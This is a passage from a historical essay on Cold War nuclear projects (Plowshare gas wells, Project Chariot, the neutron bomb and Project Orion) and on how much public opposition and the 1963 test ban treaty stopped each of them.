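The programme's defenders thought it had stopped too early. In March 1974 the AEC's chairman wrote to GAO that none of the problems was serious enough to rule out the method. The chairman also complained that the rival technique, massive hydraulic fracturing, which cracks the rock by pumping in fluid at high pressure, seemed to have fewer problems only because nobody had studied it as closely. The government had spent nothing on hydraulic fracturing of this kind before fiscal year 1974.

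The defenders' main hope was to fire several 100-kiloton explosives in one well, 5 to 30 minutes apart. This would break far more rock than a single explosive of that size without shaking the ground harder. According to GAO, a classified Livermore study found that gas would be substantially cheaper if the explosives were fired in sequence rather than all at once. The AEC had planned to test the method with five explosives in Wyoming, in an experiment called Wagon Wheel, but by early 1974 it had not decided whether to ask for the money. Ballou pointed out that government and industry spending on nuclear gas wells had come to little more than 5 percent of the price of one plant for making gas from coal.

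On paper, the method could compete. A task force of officials, academics and gas companies estimated what gas from Wyoming's Green River Basin would cost at the wellhead in 1980, including a 15 percent return for investors. It arrived at 66 cents per thousand cubic feet with nuclear explosives and 63 cents with hydraulic fracturing. GAO then varied the assumptions:

| Method | Favourable assumptions | Unfavourable assumptions |
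|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosives | $0.51 | $1.10 |
| Hydraulic fracturing | $0.63 | $0.89 |

The average price of gas in 1980 turned out to be $1.59, so either method could have made money if these estimates were right.

There are good reasons to doubt the nuclear estimates. The task force's plan called for 29,680 explosives to recover between 240 and 300 trillion cubic feet of gas, or 8 to 10 billion cubic feet for each explosive. Gasbuggy's explosive was likely to free less than 1 billion, and Rulison's 2 to 6 billion. Those explosives were less than half as powerful as the planned ones, so the comparison is a little harsh, but Rio Blanco was the only attempt to do better. The estimates also relied on the 1964 price for explosives and the assumption that the cracks would stay open for decades. A Bureau of Mines official thought the cracks at Gasbuggy and Rulison might already be closing,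 but the AEC disputed this.

A few more tests would have shown whether firing the explosives in sequence worked, and might have lowered the price. But Ballou, who hoped the country would return to the method, conceded that it did not look much cheaper than the alternatives.

### Was it cost or radioactivity?

The tritium had little effect on the finances of the experiments themselves. Rulison would have failed commercially even if its gas had been uncontaminated, because the tritium cost Austral at most about $1 million in sales at the 1969 price, and the project lost several times that much.

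The commercial programme is a harder case. Some of its extra costs came directly from radioactivity. The task force added about 10 cents per thousand cubic feet for equipment to cool the gas, remove carbon dioxide and dispose of radioactive water. Only part of that was for the water. The gas sold for $1.59, so even the full 10 cents would not have made it commercially unviable.

The number of explosions would have been a much greater problem. The task force expected the work to take 35 to 65 years, which means more than one nuclear explosion a day. Rulison led to 326 successful damage claims totaling $155,676. Before Rio Blanco, everyone within about 7.5 miles had to leave, people up to 14.5 miles away had to stay out of buildings, and miners had to come up from all eight mines within 53 miles. Commercial gas fields might have needed such precautions four times a year for 5 to 30 hours each,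 although the AEC expected no more than 8 hours and planned to compensate people for the inconvenience.

The AEC could not sell its explosions to gas companies unless Congress changed the law, and bills to do that failed in 1968, 1969 and 1972. Protests in Colorado made a later bill less likely to pass. The AEC admitted in its final report on Plowshare, quoted by Distillations, that "the whole concept tends to appall people".

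Unlike Sundial, this technology clearly appealed to companies with money, and they had no proven substitute for it in the Rocky Mountains. Hydraulic fracturing was failing there too. Less than a mile from the Rio Blanco explosions, the first attempt at fracturing produced gas at between an eighth and a fifth of the predicted rate. If nuclear explosions had been harmless to outsiders, the companies would have had good reason to keep trying them as gas prices rose, though they might well have failed.

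At the start of 1973, before Rio Blanco, the chance that nuclear gas wells would ever be used regularly was perhaps 5 percent. If the explosions had been harmless, it might have been 30 percent. Both figures are guesses, but the 25-point difference is much larger than the 5-point difference for the nuclear bomber or Pluto. The same calculation as for the weedkiller gives about a one in four chance (25 in 95) that concern about harm stopped nuclear gas wells. They were more probably abandoned because the explosions freed too little gas.

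Hydraulic fracturing eventually improved, and companies have drilled extensively for gas around the Rulison site in recent years. The Energy Department tests gas from the nearby wells for tritium, and as of 2018 it had found none from the explosion.

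## Public opposition in Alaska, Colorado and Europe

Opponents of a technology can seldom stop it themselves, so they have to influence someone who can. They can sue, which may delay a project until its money runs out, even if they lose. They can persuade politicians to withdraw support, or win rules that make the technology more expensive. In some places they can force a public vote. Opponents of Project Plowshare tried all of these in Alaska and Colorado. Opponents of the neutron bomb, mostly in Europe, concentrated on politicians.

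### Project Chariot

Plowshare's first serious project was a harbour at Cape Thompson, on the north-west coast of Alaska. In the version Teller described in 1960, the AEC would bury four 100-kiloton explosives and two one-megaton explosives and set them off in a chain. The AEC later switched to smaller explosives, which cut the cost by several million dollars.

The Inupiat village of Point Hope is 32 miles from the project's site, according to the Department of Energy, and its residents depended on the area for hunting caribou. Pell recounts that the project's promoters repeatedly called the site "a barren wasteland". The villagers knew about the 1954 Castle Bravo fallout. They set up a village council and wrote letters questioning the AEC's right to use the land. "I'm pretty sure you don't like to see your homeland blasted," Kitty Kinneeveauk told AEC officials at a meeting in March 1960.

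The University of Alaska was enthusiastic at first. In 1959 it gave Teller an honorary doctorate and received a $107,000 AEC contract to study the project's environmental effects, according to the university's *Look before detonating nukes*. Some of its biologists had complained that the AEC had no plans for ecological studies. The AEC eventually published 42 such studies in a 1,200-page volume, which many people consider the first environmental impact statement.

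The biologists found that plants and animals around Cape Thompson were already unusually radioactive, though nobody had set off a nuclear explosion nearby. Lichens, which take much of their nourishment from the air and rain, had collected fallout from hundreds of weapons tests around the world. Caribou ate the lichens and local people ate the caribou, so the people had alarmingly high levels of radioactivity in their bodies. This undermined the argument that a remote site was safe.

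Point Hope's residents joined with other Inupiat communities, a national association for Native Americans, and conservationists to oppose Chariot. By 1962 the AEC had put the project on indefinite hold, though Pell notes that it never formally cancelled it. The Department of Energy's *Chariot, Alaska, Site* says the AEC stopped work "because of strong public opposition". This explanation is convenient for the department, which inherited the site and has to deal with Point Hope over its upkeep, but the department is also admitting that its predecessor lost to the project's opponents.

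A rival explanation is that the AEC no longer needed Chariot, because the Sedan test in July 1962 had given it a very large crater to study in Nevada. And nobody had ever needed the harbour. According to Distillations, the sea there is frozen for nine months of the year, and the coal Teller hoped to ship was far away and accessible only by dog team. Teller struggled to justify the project except as proof that it could work.

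Both points have some force, but a single explosion in the desert could not show how a row of them would behave on a frozen coast, and the lack of a customer since 1958 had not stopped the AEC. A pause in nuclear testing also helped the opponents. The United States and the Soviet Union suspended tests from November 1958 until the Soviet Union resumed in August 1961, so the AEC could not have blasted the harbour in those years even without local opposition. The pause gave the villagers and biologists nearly three years to organise and collect evidence.

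At the start of 1960 there was perhaps a 25 percent chance that the AEC would ever go ahead with Chariot. If everyone had known that the explosions were harmless, the chance might have been 55 percent, since the AEC was willing to pay for a demonstration. These guesses imply a 40 percent chance (30 in 75) that concern about harm stopped the project. A reviewer of Dan O'Neill's history of Chariot, *The Firecracker Boys* (1994), thinks Arctic Alaska "narrowly escaped". If so, the opposition mattered more than this estimate implies.

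The opponents saved Cape Thompson, but the AEC went on blasting craters in Nevada. Government scientists still contaminated soil at Cape Thompson in 1962, while studying how radioactive material from a buried explosion might spread, and then buried that soil. The Department of Energy removed it in 1993, according to EECAP's *Project Chariot Information*.

### Lawsuits and a vote in Colorado

In Colorado, opponents of the nuclear gas wells first went to court. They had no state permit to contest, because Austral Oil held the lease at Rulison and didn't need the state's approval. Legal challenges by conservation groups and bad weather helped delay the explosion several times, but it went off in September 1969. Distillations reports that activists and citizens' groups sued the AEC in federal courts and lost. Rulison's sponsors could wait because the project was a single explosion, whereas delay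 can ruin a half-built reactor.

Under the National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in January 1970, the AEC had to publish an environmental impact statement and ask for public comment before Rio Blanco. It received many comments. A member of the Sierra Club, an environmental organisation, called local people "the nation's guinea pigs", and a member of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy thought the project a waste of uranium. But the law required the AEC only to describe the harm. The AEC predicted in its statement that nobody nearby would receive more than 1 percent of the natural background dose, called this an unavoidable adverse impact, and went ahead with the explosions in May 1973. The paperwork was still a burden, and in 1976 the official who called nuclear gas wells commercially unattractive also complained of "voluminous environmental statements".

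Opponents then turned to the ballot, and on 5 November 1974 Coloradans voted on an amendment to the state constitution. The text, in Justia's *Article 26 Nuclear Detonations*, forbids anyone to detonate a nuclear explosive in the state, or put one in the ground for that purpose, unless voters have first approved "that detonation" in a statewide vote. Another section requires proof that money is available to pay for any damage. Ann Arbor District Library's *Colorado To Vote On Nuclear Blasts*, a press report from the time, adds that whoever wanted the explosion would have to pay for the election.

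The amendment passed by 399,818 votes to 291,284, or 58 percent to 42, according to Ballotpedia's *Colorado 1974 ballot measures*. The margin was closer to four to three than to the three to two given in the press report. A large minority voted against making further nuclear explosions harder to carry out, even though two sets of explosions had already taken place without leading to any gas sales.

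The vote probably did not stop anything. The last Plowshare explosion was eighteen months earlier, and the disappointing tests at Rio Blanco had begun a year before the vote. The next experiment under discussion, Wagon Wheel, did not go ahead either, even though it was in Wyoming, where the amendment did not apply.

The amendment could still have mattered later, when gas prices rose. Commercial production would have required thousands of nuclear explosives across the Rocky Mountains, and the amendment seems to require a vote on each one set off in Colorado, so no gas company could have planned production there. Nobody has tried to set off a nuclear explosive in Colorado since the amendment passed, so it is not known whether it would bind the federal government.

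### What the neutron bomb was for

The case that the neutron bomb would be useful was much stronger. Blast radius grows with the cube root of yield, so a bomb with a tenth of the yield wrecks buildings out to 46 percent of the distance. The lethal range of radiation shrinks by only about a third when the yield drops from 10 kilotons to 1, because air absorbs radiation exponentially. Radiation from even an ordinary 1-kiloton bomb kills people somewhat beyond the area of heavy blast damage. A neutron bomb widens that gap by taking more of its energy from fusion, which releases more and faster neutrons than fission does for the same energy.

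Samuel Cohen of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the armed forces, thought of the neutron bomb in 1958. He always claimed that working it out took him about 20 minutes with a slide rule. A test in 1962 succeeded, but the Pentagon had little interest in the weapon until the 1970s, when it began to worry about how the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) would defend West Germany.

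The Soviet Union and its allies had far more tanks than NATO. NATO planned, if necessary, to stop them with small nuclear weapons fired from howitzers or carried by Lance, a missile with a range of about 75 miles. Much of the destruction would have fallen on West German towns, so NATO's threat to use these weapons was not very convincing. Neutron warheads would kill tank crews while doing less damage to the towns. Unlike Pluto, they had a military customer. In 1976 the Defense Department asked for neutron warheads for both Lance and the eight-inch howitzer.

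The main objection to the neutron bomb was that it would be easier to use because it did less damage. *The Neutron Bomb in America, 1975-1981* (Viola, 2015) describes two articles that the *New York Times* printed in July 1977. Herbert Scoville, a former deputy director of the CIA, argued that the weapon would weaken the barrier between conventional and nuclear war, and that American security depended on strengthening that barrier. Teller argued that an effective defence would make an attack less likely, and proposed using such weapons only on friendly territory that an enemy had invaded.

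Scoville and Teller both thought the neutron bomb more usable than its predecessors, but they disagreed about whether it would deter Soviet leaders before it tempted American leaders to use it. Theodore Weiss, the New York congressman who led the opposition in the House of Representatives, made the more practical objection that armies had destroyed 5,000 tanks in the 1973 Arab-Israeli war without nuclear weapons.

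### A budget item becomes a scandal

On 6 June 1977 Walter Pincus reported in the *Washington Post* that money for a "neutron killer warhead" was hidden in the budget of the Energy Research and Development Administration. The newspaper had already described such weapons in 1959, and American officials had discussed them with NATO allies in 1976 without hearing any objections. But neither President Carter nor Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, had known about the programme. As Pincus told van Dijk (*Prelude to the Euromissile Crisis*, 2015), he was already sceptical of battlefield nuclear weapons and disliked that the government was about to produce a new one without a public debate.

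Opponents soon described the neutron bomb as a weapon that killed people and spared buildings. This was unfair, since the bomb would have destroyed everything close to it, but officials never managed to correct the impression. In West Germany Egon Bahr, a leading Social Democrat, called the bomb "a symbol of the perversion of thought". In August 1977, 44 percent of Americans favoured building it and 37 percent were opposed. In one week that September, however, the White House received 397 letters against it and 4 in favour. By 1978, 47 percent of Americans were against it.

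The largest campaign was in the Netherlands. The Dutch Communist Party had just lost five of its seven seats in the lower house of parliament and needed a popular cause. Its "Stop the Neutron Bomb" campaign collected 1.2 million signatures. The Protestant Council of Churches also opposed the weapon, as did many officials in the foreign and defence ministries. In March 1978 the defence minister, Roelof Kruisinga, resigned, citing moral objections to it. Five days later parliament voted to tell the NATO allies that it opposed production, and on 19 March about 50,000 people demonstrated in Amsterdam.

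The Soviet Union supported the campaign, but how much it spent is unclear. The CIA estimated that copying the whole Soviet effort against the bomb would have cost the American government over $100 million. Van Dijk doubts this, because East Germany, one of the Soviet Union's main partners in the campaign, spent only about half a million Dutch guilders, or roughly $250,000. Money does not explain why the campaign did much better in some countries than in others. The Dutch ambassador in Moscow reported that Soviet officials were disappointed with the results in West Germany and Belgium. Both the CIA and Dutch intelligence recognised that popular opposition in the Netherlands was genuine.

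### Why nobody would ask for it

Carter did not want to build a weapon for Europe unless European governments promised to take it. According to Brzezinski, Carter "did not wish the world to think of him as an ogre". Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor, thought the United States should decide on production first and talk about deployment later. Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, had told Carter in July 1977 that the Europeans would accept the weapon if the Americans pressed them, but "would breathe easier if you should cancel".

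Declassified documents show that Schmidt was more willing to accept deployment than he could admit in public. The State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Federal Republic of Germany* gives the American ambassador's account of a private conversation on 23 January 1978. Schmidt complained that Washington was in effect asking Europeans to decide on production, which was especially awkward for West Germany because it had agreed not to have its own nuclear weapons. But he said Carter could rely on him if arms talks failed and deployment became necessary.

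Over the next two months the Americans and West Germans worked out a compromise. The United States would announce production but offer not to deploy the weapon if the Soviet Union gave up the SS-20, a new missile that could reach all of western Europe. If the Soviet Union refused, NATO would accept neutron warheads after about two years. The table, drawn from van Dijk's account, gives the positions of the main European governments in February and March 1978.

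| Country | Position |
|---|---|
| West Germany | Would accept the weapon if talks failed, provided that at least one other ally took it too |
| Netherlands | The cabinet had "serious concerns" but would not break with NATO; officials ruled out deployment on Dutch soil |
| Belgium | Officials privately expected to have to accept the weapon if talks failed, but the government was reluctant to say so |
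| Denmark | Allowed no nuclear weapons on its territory in peacetime |
| Norway | Not ready to support deployment |

West Germany's condition was hard to meet because Belgium and the Netherlands were the only other suitable places for the weapon, and neither would volunteer. The compromise avoided this problem by letting NATO's secretary-general announce the alliance's support while reluctant governments said nothing.

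### Carter's deferral

On the weekend of 18 March Carter reviewed the agreement and refused to go ahead, which stunned his advisers. On 31 March the deputy secretary of state, Warren Christopher, flew to Hamburg to warn Schmidt. Christopher reported in the State Department's *Telegram from the Embassy in the United Kingdom* that Schmidt "could not hide his astonishment". Schmidt wanted Carter to understand that West Germany had agreed to the whole plan, including eventual deployment on its soil. When Schmidt asked which countries had reservations about production, Christopher named the Netherlands, Norway, Denmark and Belgium.

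Schmidt's foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, went to Washington on 4 April. Carter asked whether West Germany would take the weapon alone, and Genscher could only repeat the conditions. Three days later, in the *Enhanced Radiation Weapons Statement by the President* (1978), Carter announced that he was deferring production. The final decision would depend partly on Soviet restraint, and meanwhile the Pentagon would modernise the Lance and howitzer warheads so that neutron parts could be added later. Carter had wanted to cancel the weapon altogether, but his advisers had talked him out of it.

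Schmidt defended the decision in parliament a week later. He also said West Germany had told Washington six months earlier that it would accept the weapon, according to The Press' *Support for Carter* (1978). That date looks too early, because West Germany's security council had not settled its position by October, and van Dijk dates its formal position to 20 January.

Historians disagree about why Carter backed out. Van Dijk thinks Dutch resistance mattered less than many people believed at the time, and finds no evidence that Carter singled it out. In Van Dijk's view, widespread public aversion to the weapon mattered more, because it left Carter without enough political support. Viola argues instead that Carter deferred production because he did not think the weapon was militarily useful. Carter feared that any use of nuclear weapons might escalate out of control, and he did not consider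 this one "more wicked or immoral" than the others.

Viola's own evidence fits van Dijk's explanation better. In August 1978, four months after the deferral, Carter told Brzezinski that he would be willing to produce and deploy the weapon "if Europeans will commit to accept them". A president who thought it useless would hardly have said that. In March, Carter had noted in his diary that the allies didn't want it anyway. European governments had been ready to accept the compromise, but fear of their voters had made them attach so many conditions that Carter did not trust their promises. Opposition within his own administration may also have influenced Carter. Harold Brown, then defence secretary, later told van Dijk that objections from Andrew Young, the American ambassador to the United Nations, had helped to decide the matter.

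### Reagan's order

The deferral did not stop all the work. Viola finds that the United States began making parts for neutron warheads between 1978 and 1980, and quotes Carter telling the premier of Bavaria in March 1980 that "we are still building the neutron bomb". Air & Space Forces Magazine gives a more cautious account, that the new warheads had room for a special component that nobody would build without a separate decision. If Viola is right, Carter deferred little more than the final assembly.

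Ronald Reagan took office in January 1981, and in August he announced that the United States would produce the warheads but keep them at home. FAS (2012) reports that the weapon's name is still blacked out in the declassified directive, though FAS analyst Hans Kristensen thinks the missing words are almost certainly "enhanced radiation", the official term for neutron weapons. Reagan did not ask any European government for a commitment. Schmidt, who had wanted Carter to decide on production alone, endorsed the decision.

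Reagan could build the neutron warheads more easily because the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan and American voters were in a more assertive mood after the hostage crisis in Iran. NATO was also preparing to deploy new cruise missiles and Pershing II ballistic missiles in Europe, and its officials did not want a second quarrel at the same time. Keeping the neutron warheads in the United States allowed Reagan to build them while sparing the allies an argument with their voters.

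The warheads stayed in storage until the Cold War ended. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush ordered the elimination of all American ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, including the neutron warheads, because a surprise Soviet invasion of western Europe was no longer a realistic threat.

### How much the protests changed

The neutron bomb meets the criteria that most of the other projects fail. It was feasible, since the Army had briefly fielded a neutron warhead on Sprint, and the Pentagon and most of NATO's senior officers wanted it. Public concern also clearly affected the decision. Brown thought that without Pincus's articles the warheads "would have been deployed and nobody would have noticed".

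Some of that concern was self-interested, since Europeans feared a nuclear war in their own towns. But the United States had the power to produce the weapon, and the people of Amsterdam and Hamburg were not an American president's constituents. If Carter held back because European voters were afraid, his decision counts as restraint.

The restraint on the neutron bomb is less impressive because NATO had a substitute. It kept the fission warheads it already had for its Lance missiles and howitzers. These would have done more damage to surrounding towns, so the protesters' success left Europe with the more destructive weapons. Robert Hunter, who worked for Brzezinski at the time, later said that the neutron bomb "wasn't key to the strategy of the Alliance" and didn't really matter either way.

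In early March 1978 there was perhaps a 50 percent chance that neutron warheads would eventually go to Europe. Without any worry about civilians or escalation, the chance might have been 85 percent. These are guesses again, but they imply a 70 percent chance (35 in 50) that concern about harm kept the weapon out, far higher than for Chariot or the gas wells. Among the seven projects, this is the strongest case for the power of public opinion. But the protests only delayed production of the weapon, by about three years, or perhaps less if Carter was already having the parts made.

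Other countries' experience suggests that the temptation to deploy neutron weapons was limited. France began producing one in 1982 under François Mitterrand, a Socialist, and cancelled it in 1986 when the conservative Jacques Chirac became prime minister. One would expect the reverse if pressure from the anti-nuclear left had been decisive. China has tested neutron bombs and, by numerous accounts, possesses them, but nobody has shown that it deployed any. Protesters could not have forced the Chinese government to hold back, so it may have had little use for the weapon.

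The protests against the missiles that NATO deployed in the 1980s were larger, but they failed. In the autumn of 1981, about 300,000 people gathered in London's Hyde Park to oppose the cruise missiles. But NATO had agreed in 1979 to deploy them, and the American president wanted them. The earlier protest against the neutron bomb may have made this one harder to win. ADST, which collects the recollections of American diplomats, reports that the neutron bomb fiasco made the Carter administration more determined to get the new missiles into Europe.

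## Treaties and the bomb-propelled spacecraft

Public fear of fallout helped produce the Limited Test Ban Treaty in 1963. The treaty made it illegal to fly Project Orion, a spacecraft propelled by nuclear bombs, and ruled out most large-scale digging with nuclear explosives. Orion never flew and nobody dug a canal that way, but the treaty may not be the reason, because governments also agree to give up technologies they have already lost interest in.

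A treaty causes non-deployment only if someone with power would otherwise have gone ahead. Comparing dates helps to establish this, as it does with protests, but a ban can also stop a project early, when budget officials refuse to fund initial development because deployment would be illegal. If the negotiators acted out of concern for other people, a project stopped by their treaty counts as restraint, even if none of them had heard of the project.

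### What the treaty banned, and why

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 5 August 1963. It forbids nuclear weapon tests and "any other nuclear explosion" in the air, in space and under water. It allows underground explosions unless they cause "radioactive debris to be present" outside the country that sets them off.

The U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space* gives fallout and the arms race as the reasons for the negotiations. Castle Bravo had given the crew of a Japanese fishing boat radiation sickness, and radioactive rain from a Soviet hydrogen bomb later fell on Japan. The talks took eight years, mainly because the two sides could not agree how to check for secret underground tests, which are hard to tell from earthquakes. The Americans eventually asked for at least seven inspections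 a year, and the Soviets would allow three. In July 1963 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, proposed leaving out underground tests, and the negotiators then finished within ten days. Both governments expected to go on developing weapons underground, according to *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions*, a report for Congress, so the treaty did fairly little to limit their weapons programmes.

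The Americans had wanted an exception for peaceful explosions. On 17 July their negotiator, Harriman, reported in *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* that the Soviet foreign minister seemed ready to accept a clause allowing countries to withdraw if the Americans dropped the exception. The clause would help President Kennedy win over the Senate. The Americans hoped an amendment might restore the exception later. The acting secretary of state told Kennedy that the treaty covered peaceful explosions because, without extra controls, nobody could reliably tell them from weapon tests.

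Freeman Dyson, a physicist who had worked on Orion, spent that summer at the government's new Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. In Web of Stories' *Work with the Disarmament Agency*, he recalls that Harriman's question reached him on a Friday afternoon, after his superiors had gone home, and that he said yes. But the telegrams show that Washington had approved the trade by Tuesday 16 July, and Dyson suspected that many other people had been consulted.

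### How Orion would have flown

Stanislaw Ulam, who had helped design the hydrogen bomb, and his colleague Cornelius Everett described a bomb-propelled vehicle in 1955. Theodore Taylor, a former weapon designer at Los Alamos, began serious work on one in 1958 at General Atomic, a San Diego company.

The ship would have dropped small nuclear bombs behind it, one after another. Each would have exploded at a set distance, and the debris would have struck a heavy "pusher plate" at the back of the ship and driven it forward. Shock absorbers between the plate and the rest of the ship would have smoothed the jolts into a push that a crew could withstand. The debris would have been hot enough to vaporise any metal, but it would have touched the plate too briefly to do more than superficial damage.

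The attraction was the speed of the exhaust. All rockets move by throwing material backwards, and the faster it leaves, the less of it they need:

*starting weight ÷ final weight = e^(change in speed ÷ exhaust speed)*

where *e* is about 2.7. According to Dyson (1965), in *Death of a Project*, the limit is about 4 kilometres per second for chemical rockets, set by the temperature of the burning fuel. It is about 8 for rockets that heat gas in a reactor, because the reactor must not melt. Suppose a trip to another planet and back needs changes of speed adding up to 20 kilometres per second. A ship that weighs 100 tons at the end would have to start out at nearly 15,000 tons with chemical engines, and at about 1,200 tons with a reactor. With an effective exhaust speed of 20 kilometres per second, roughly what the smaller Orion designs were meant to reach, it could start out at about 270 tons.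 The comparison flatters Orion a little, because more of its final weight would have been plate and shock absorbers.

Electric engines can also produce a very fast exhaust, but their thrust is so weak that a ship takes a long time to gain speed. Orion promised both fast exhaust and high thrust. Its designers planned a ship that could take eight people and 100 tons of payload to Mars and back. Saturn rockets, the chemical boosters developed for the moon landings, would have lifted it into space, and these launches accounted for more than half of the total estimated cost.

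Taylor's team also had to show that a string of explosions would propel a vehicle without wrecking it or sending it tumbling. In November 1959, at Point Loma in San Diego, a model about a metre across threw out chemical explosives one at a time and rose well over a hundred feet. Dyson left the flying models out of his 1965 article and described them later in *Experiments with Bomb-Propelled Spaceship Models* (1972).

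He wrote that nobody had seriously challenged the project's technical findings. That may be true, but nobody had tested them very hard either. The team never set off a nuclear bomb behind a pusher plate. The nuclear aircraft had also looked better before engineers built its reactors.

### Dyson's four culprits

In an article in *Science*, written a few months after the project ended, Dyson blamed four parties for killing it, though he thought each had acted from good motives.

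The first was the Defense Department, whose Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) had started paying for Orion in 1958 without asking for a military purpose, but dropped it in 1960. The Air Force took over, but its rules required projects to meet a military need, and interplanetary travel did not. Taylor recalled in Make magazine's *Project Orion: Deep Space Force* that he spent a lot of time thinking up military uses and "got really carried away" on doomsday machines.

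Robert McNamara and Harold Brown, who had to approve the funding, saw that these uses were either spurious or undesirable, and they refused every request to expand the project.

Dyson also blamed the leaders of NASA, the civilian space agency. They needed public support, so they avoided anything that might fail spectacularly. Dyson wrote that an official who thought of Orion would picture a shipload of bombs going off together and "wiping out half of Florida". Most promoters of the test ban hadn't heard of Orion, and those who had saw it as an Air Force plan to take the arms race into space. Scientists did nothing to save it. They thought propulsion was a job for engineers, and many would rather have had a half-million-dollar telescope right away than wait fifteen years for a spaceship costing a few billion.

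Dyson had belonged to one of these groups himself, which the article doesn't mention. In Web of Stories' *The nuclear test ban and the end of Project Orion*, he says he plotted the number of nuclear tests per year and found that it doubled about every three years. Each test took three years to prepare and raised two new questions, each requiring another test. Only a ban could end this growth, so he fought for one, knowing that it "meant saying goodbye to Orion".

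Fallout had already discouraged Dyson. Physics Today's reviewer writes that in 1959 he became convinced that each mission might cause about one more case of cancer worldwide, and thought this was too much harm. Dyson remembered it a little differently. He said the team had considered the risk acceptable compared with coal mining or traffic, but he came to doubt that the public ever would.

### Whether the treaty stopped Orion

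The treaty came late in Orion's history. NASA turned the project down in February 1960, saying it would be hard to take money from more immediate projects, and turned it down again in September 1961. By then Kennedy had committed the agency to reaching the moon within the decade, and it was building chemical rockets to do it. Dyson recalled that "the real fire had gone out" of the project by the time he left, and he told Web of Stories that the team's dream of flying to Mars themselves had more or less disappeared.

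NASA first paid for a small study of Orion in 1963, the year of the treaty, and the work continued for more than a year after the signing. In 1964 the Air Force, tired of a project that McNamara would not let expand, offered to continue only if NASA made a serious contribution. NASA decided against it that December. Neither of the agencies that could have paid for the ship had ever committed to building one, although the reference site daviddarling.info calls radiation Orion's eventual undoing.

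The treaty still mattered, because without an amendment nobody could legally test the engine in the air or in space, which gave NASA another good reason to refuse. NASA's own nuclear rocket used a reactor instead of bombs, so the treaty did not forbid it, and its engines ran well in ground tests. The government cancelled it anyway in 1973, with no Mars mission in prospect.

At the start of 1963, Orion had perhaps a 2 percent chance of ever going into service. If its bombs had been harmless to everyone outside the ship, the chance might have been 10 percent. Based on these guesses, there is only about a one in twelve chance (8 in 98) that concern about harm stopped it, and that includes NASA's fear of an accident as well as the treaty. Dyson called Orion the first major expansion of technology in modern times to be "suppressed for political reasons". But most of those reasons concerned budgets,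 missions and which agency was responsible, so Orion counts as abandonment.

### When debris is "present" abroad

The treaty was a greater threat to nuclear digging, because the AEC had money for it and was already making craters. Any nuclear blast that makes a crater releases some radioactivity into the air, so whether the treaty allowed digging largely depended on how much debris had to cross a border before it was "present" there.

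AEC chairman Glenn Seaborg told the Senate in 1963 that a test would break the treaty if enough debris crossed the border to show that it came from a recent explosion. By the following spring the AEC preferred a looser reading, as U. Alexis Johnson of the State Department explained in *Memorandum From the Deputy Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs (Johnson)*. International health guides treated very low concentrations of radioactive material as "not present", and the AEC argued that only radioactivity above those accepted standards should count as a breach. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency replied that nothing in the text excused small amounts, and that other countries might accuse the United States of bad faith.

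Seaborg had a practical reason for favoring a looser reading of the treaty. In his 1969 letter to President Nixon, *Letter From the Chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (Seaborg)*, he wrote that instruments could now detect a single radioactive atom in a roomful of air, and that on a narrow reading the Soviet Union had broken the treaty about 25 times. But the looser reading was hard to reconcile with his own testimony or the treaty's wording.

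The tests made the question urgent. Palanquin, a 4-kiloton explosion in Nevada in April 1965, blew out an unexpected crater, and health officials replaced contaminated milk in some places nearby. The Soviet ambassador delivered a note about it before the end of the month, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Arms Control and Disarmament*. The Soviets were in a weak position to complain because their Chagan test that January had also dug a crater and had spread debris abroad. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty Opened for Signature* says nobody ever took the matter up, but Dean Rusk, the American secretary of state, asked the Soviet ambassador about it within about a week of the test.

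In December 1967 President Johnson met his advisers to discuss Cabriolet, a crater test of about 2.5 kilotons. The U.S. Department of State's *Notes of Meeting* records that Seaborg put the chance of a leak at 20 percent and Rusk at 50. Seaborg expected the radioactivity at the Canadian border to be about a tenth of what the air normally held. Charles Schultze, the budget director, saw no sense in paying for small tests when the larger ones to follow would need a change in the treaty. The head of the canal commission said Congress would provide no more money until somebody settled the question. The meeting ended without a decision, and the AEC fired Cabriolet the following month.

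Preparation for Schooner, the last of the crater tests, began before the treaty. The U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Decisions, June 19* (1963) shows that officials approved work on a site for it that June, but the AEC did not fire it until 8 December 1968. *Bio-Medical Division Preliminary Report for Project Schooner* (Clegg, Anspaugh and colleagues, 1969) gives its yield as 31 kilotons. Schooner released radioactivity beyond the test site. According to *The Nuclear Testing Program*, a chapter of the congressional report on containment, this is why the government approved no more crater tests.

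### How much the treaty held back digging

Ernest Graves, who ran the Army's Nuclear Cratering Group, said the treaty was the first major setback for excavation but "didn't kill it". In the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Ernest Graves*, he explains that supporters promised explosives so clean that no detectable debris would cross a border, and hoped to negotiate an exception later. He thought the promise was "really stretching credibility" and that nobody could have dug a canal in Panama under the treaty's terms.

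By 1974, the U.S. Department of State's *Report Prepared by an Interagency Study Group of the National Security Council* had concluded that environmental concerns would probably rule out nuclear digging in the United States even without the treaty. This reduces the treaty's importance but not that of the fear of fallout, which lay behind both the treaty and the environmental concerns. The Central American canal still looks mostly like a case of abandonment, because it had engineering problems that amending the treaty would not have solved.

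The Soviet Union provides a better test of the treaty's effect, since it still wanted to dig with nuclear explosives. Its planners proposed using some 250 nuclear explosions to cut part of a canal between the Pechora and Kama rivers, which would have spread detectable fallout as far as Japan. From 1969, Soviet officials spent five years pressing the Americans to consider changing the treaty, but the Americans declined to discuss it. The canal was never finished. The Soviet government presumably took the treaty seriously, given how long it sought a change, though the technical difficulties alone may have been enough to stop the project.

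Neither side enforced the treaty strictly. After two Soviet explosions in 1974 spread debris abroad, Washington complained to Moscow and noted that it had already raised 17 earlier cases, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram 12344 From the Department of State*. Keeny's (1971) *Memorandum From the Assistant Director of the Science and Technology Bureau* reports that Canada detected debris from Baneberry, an American underground test that leaked in December 1970, but told Washington that it did not regard this as a violation. Governments could overlook accidental leaks, but hundreds of planned releases would have been much harder to ignore.

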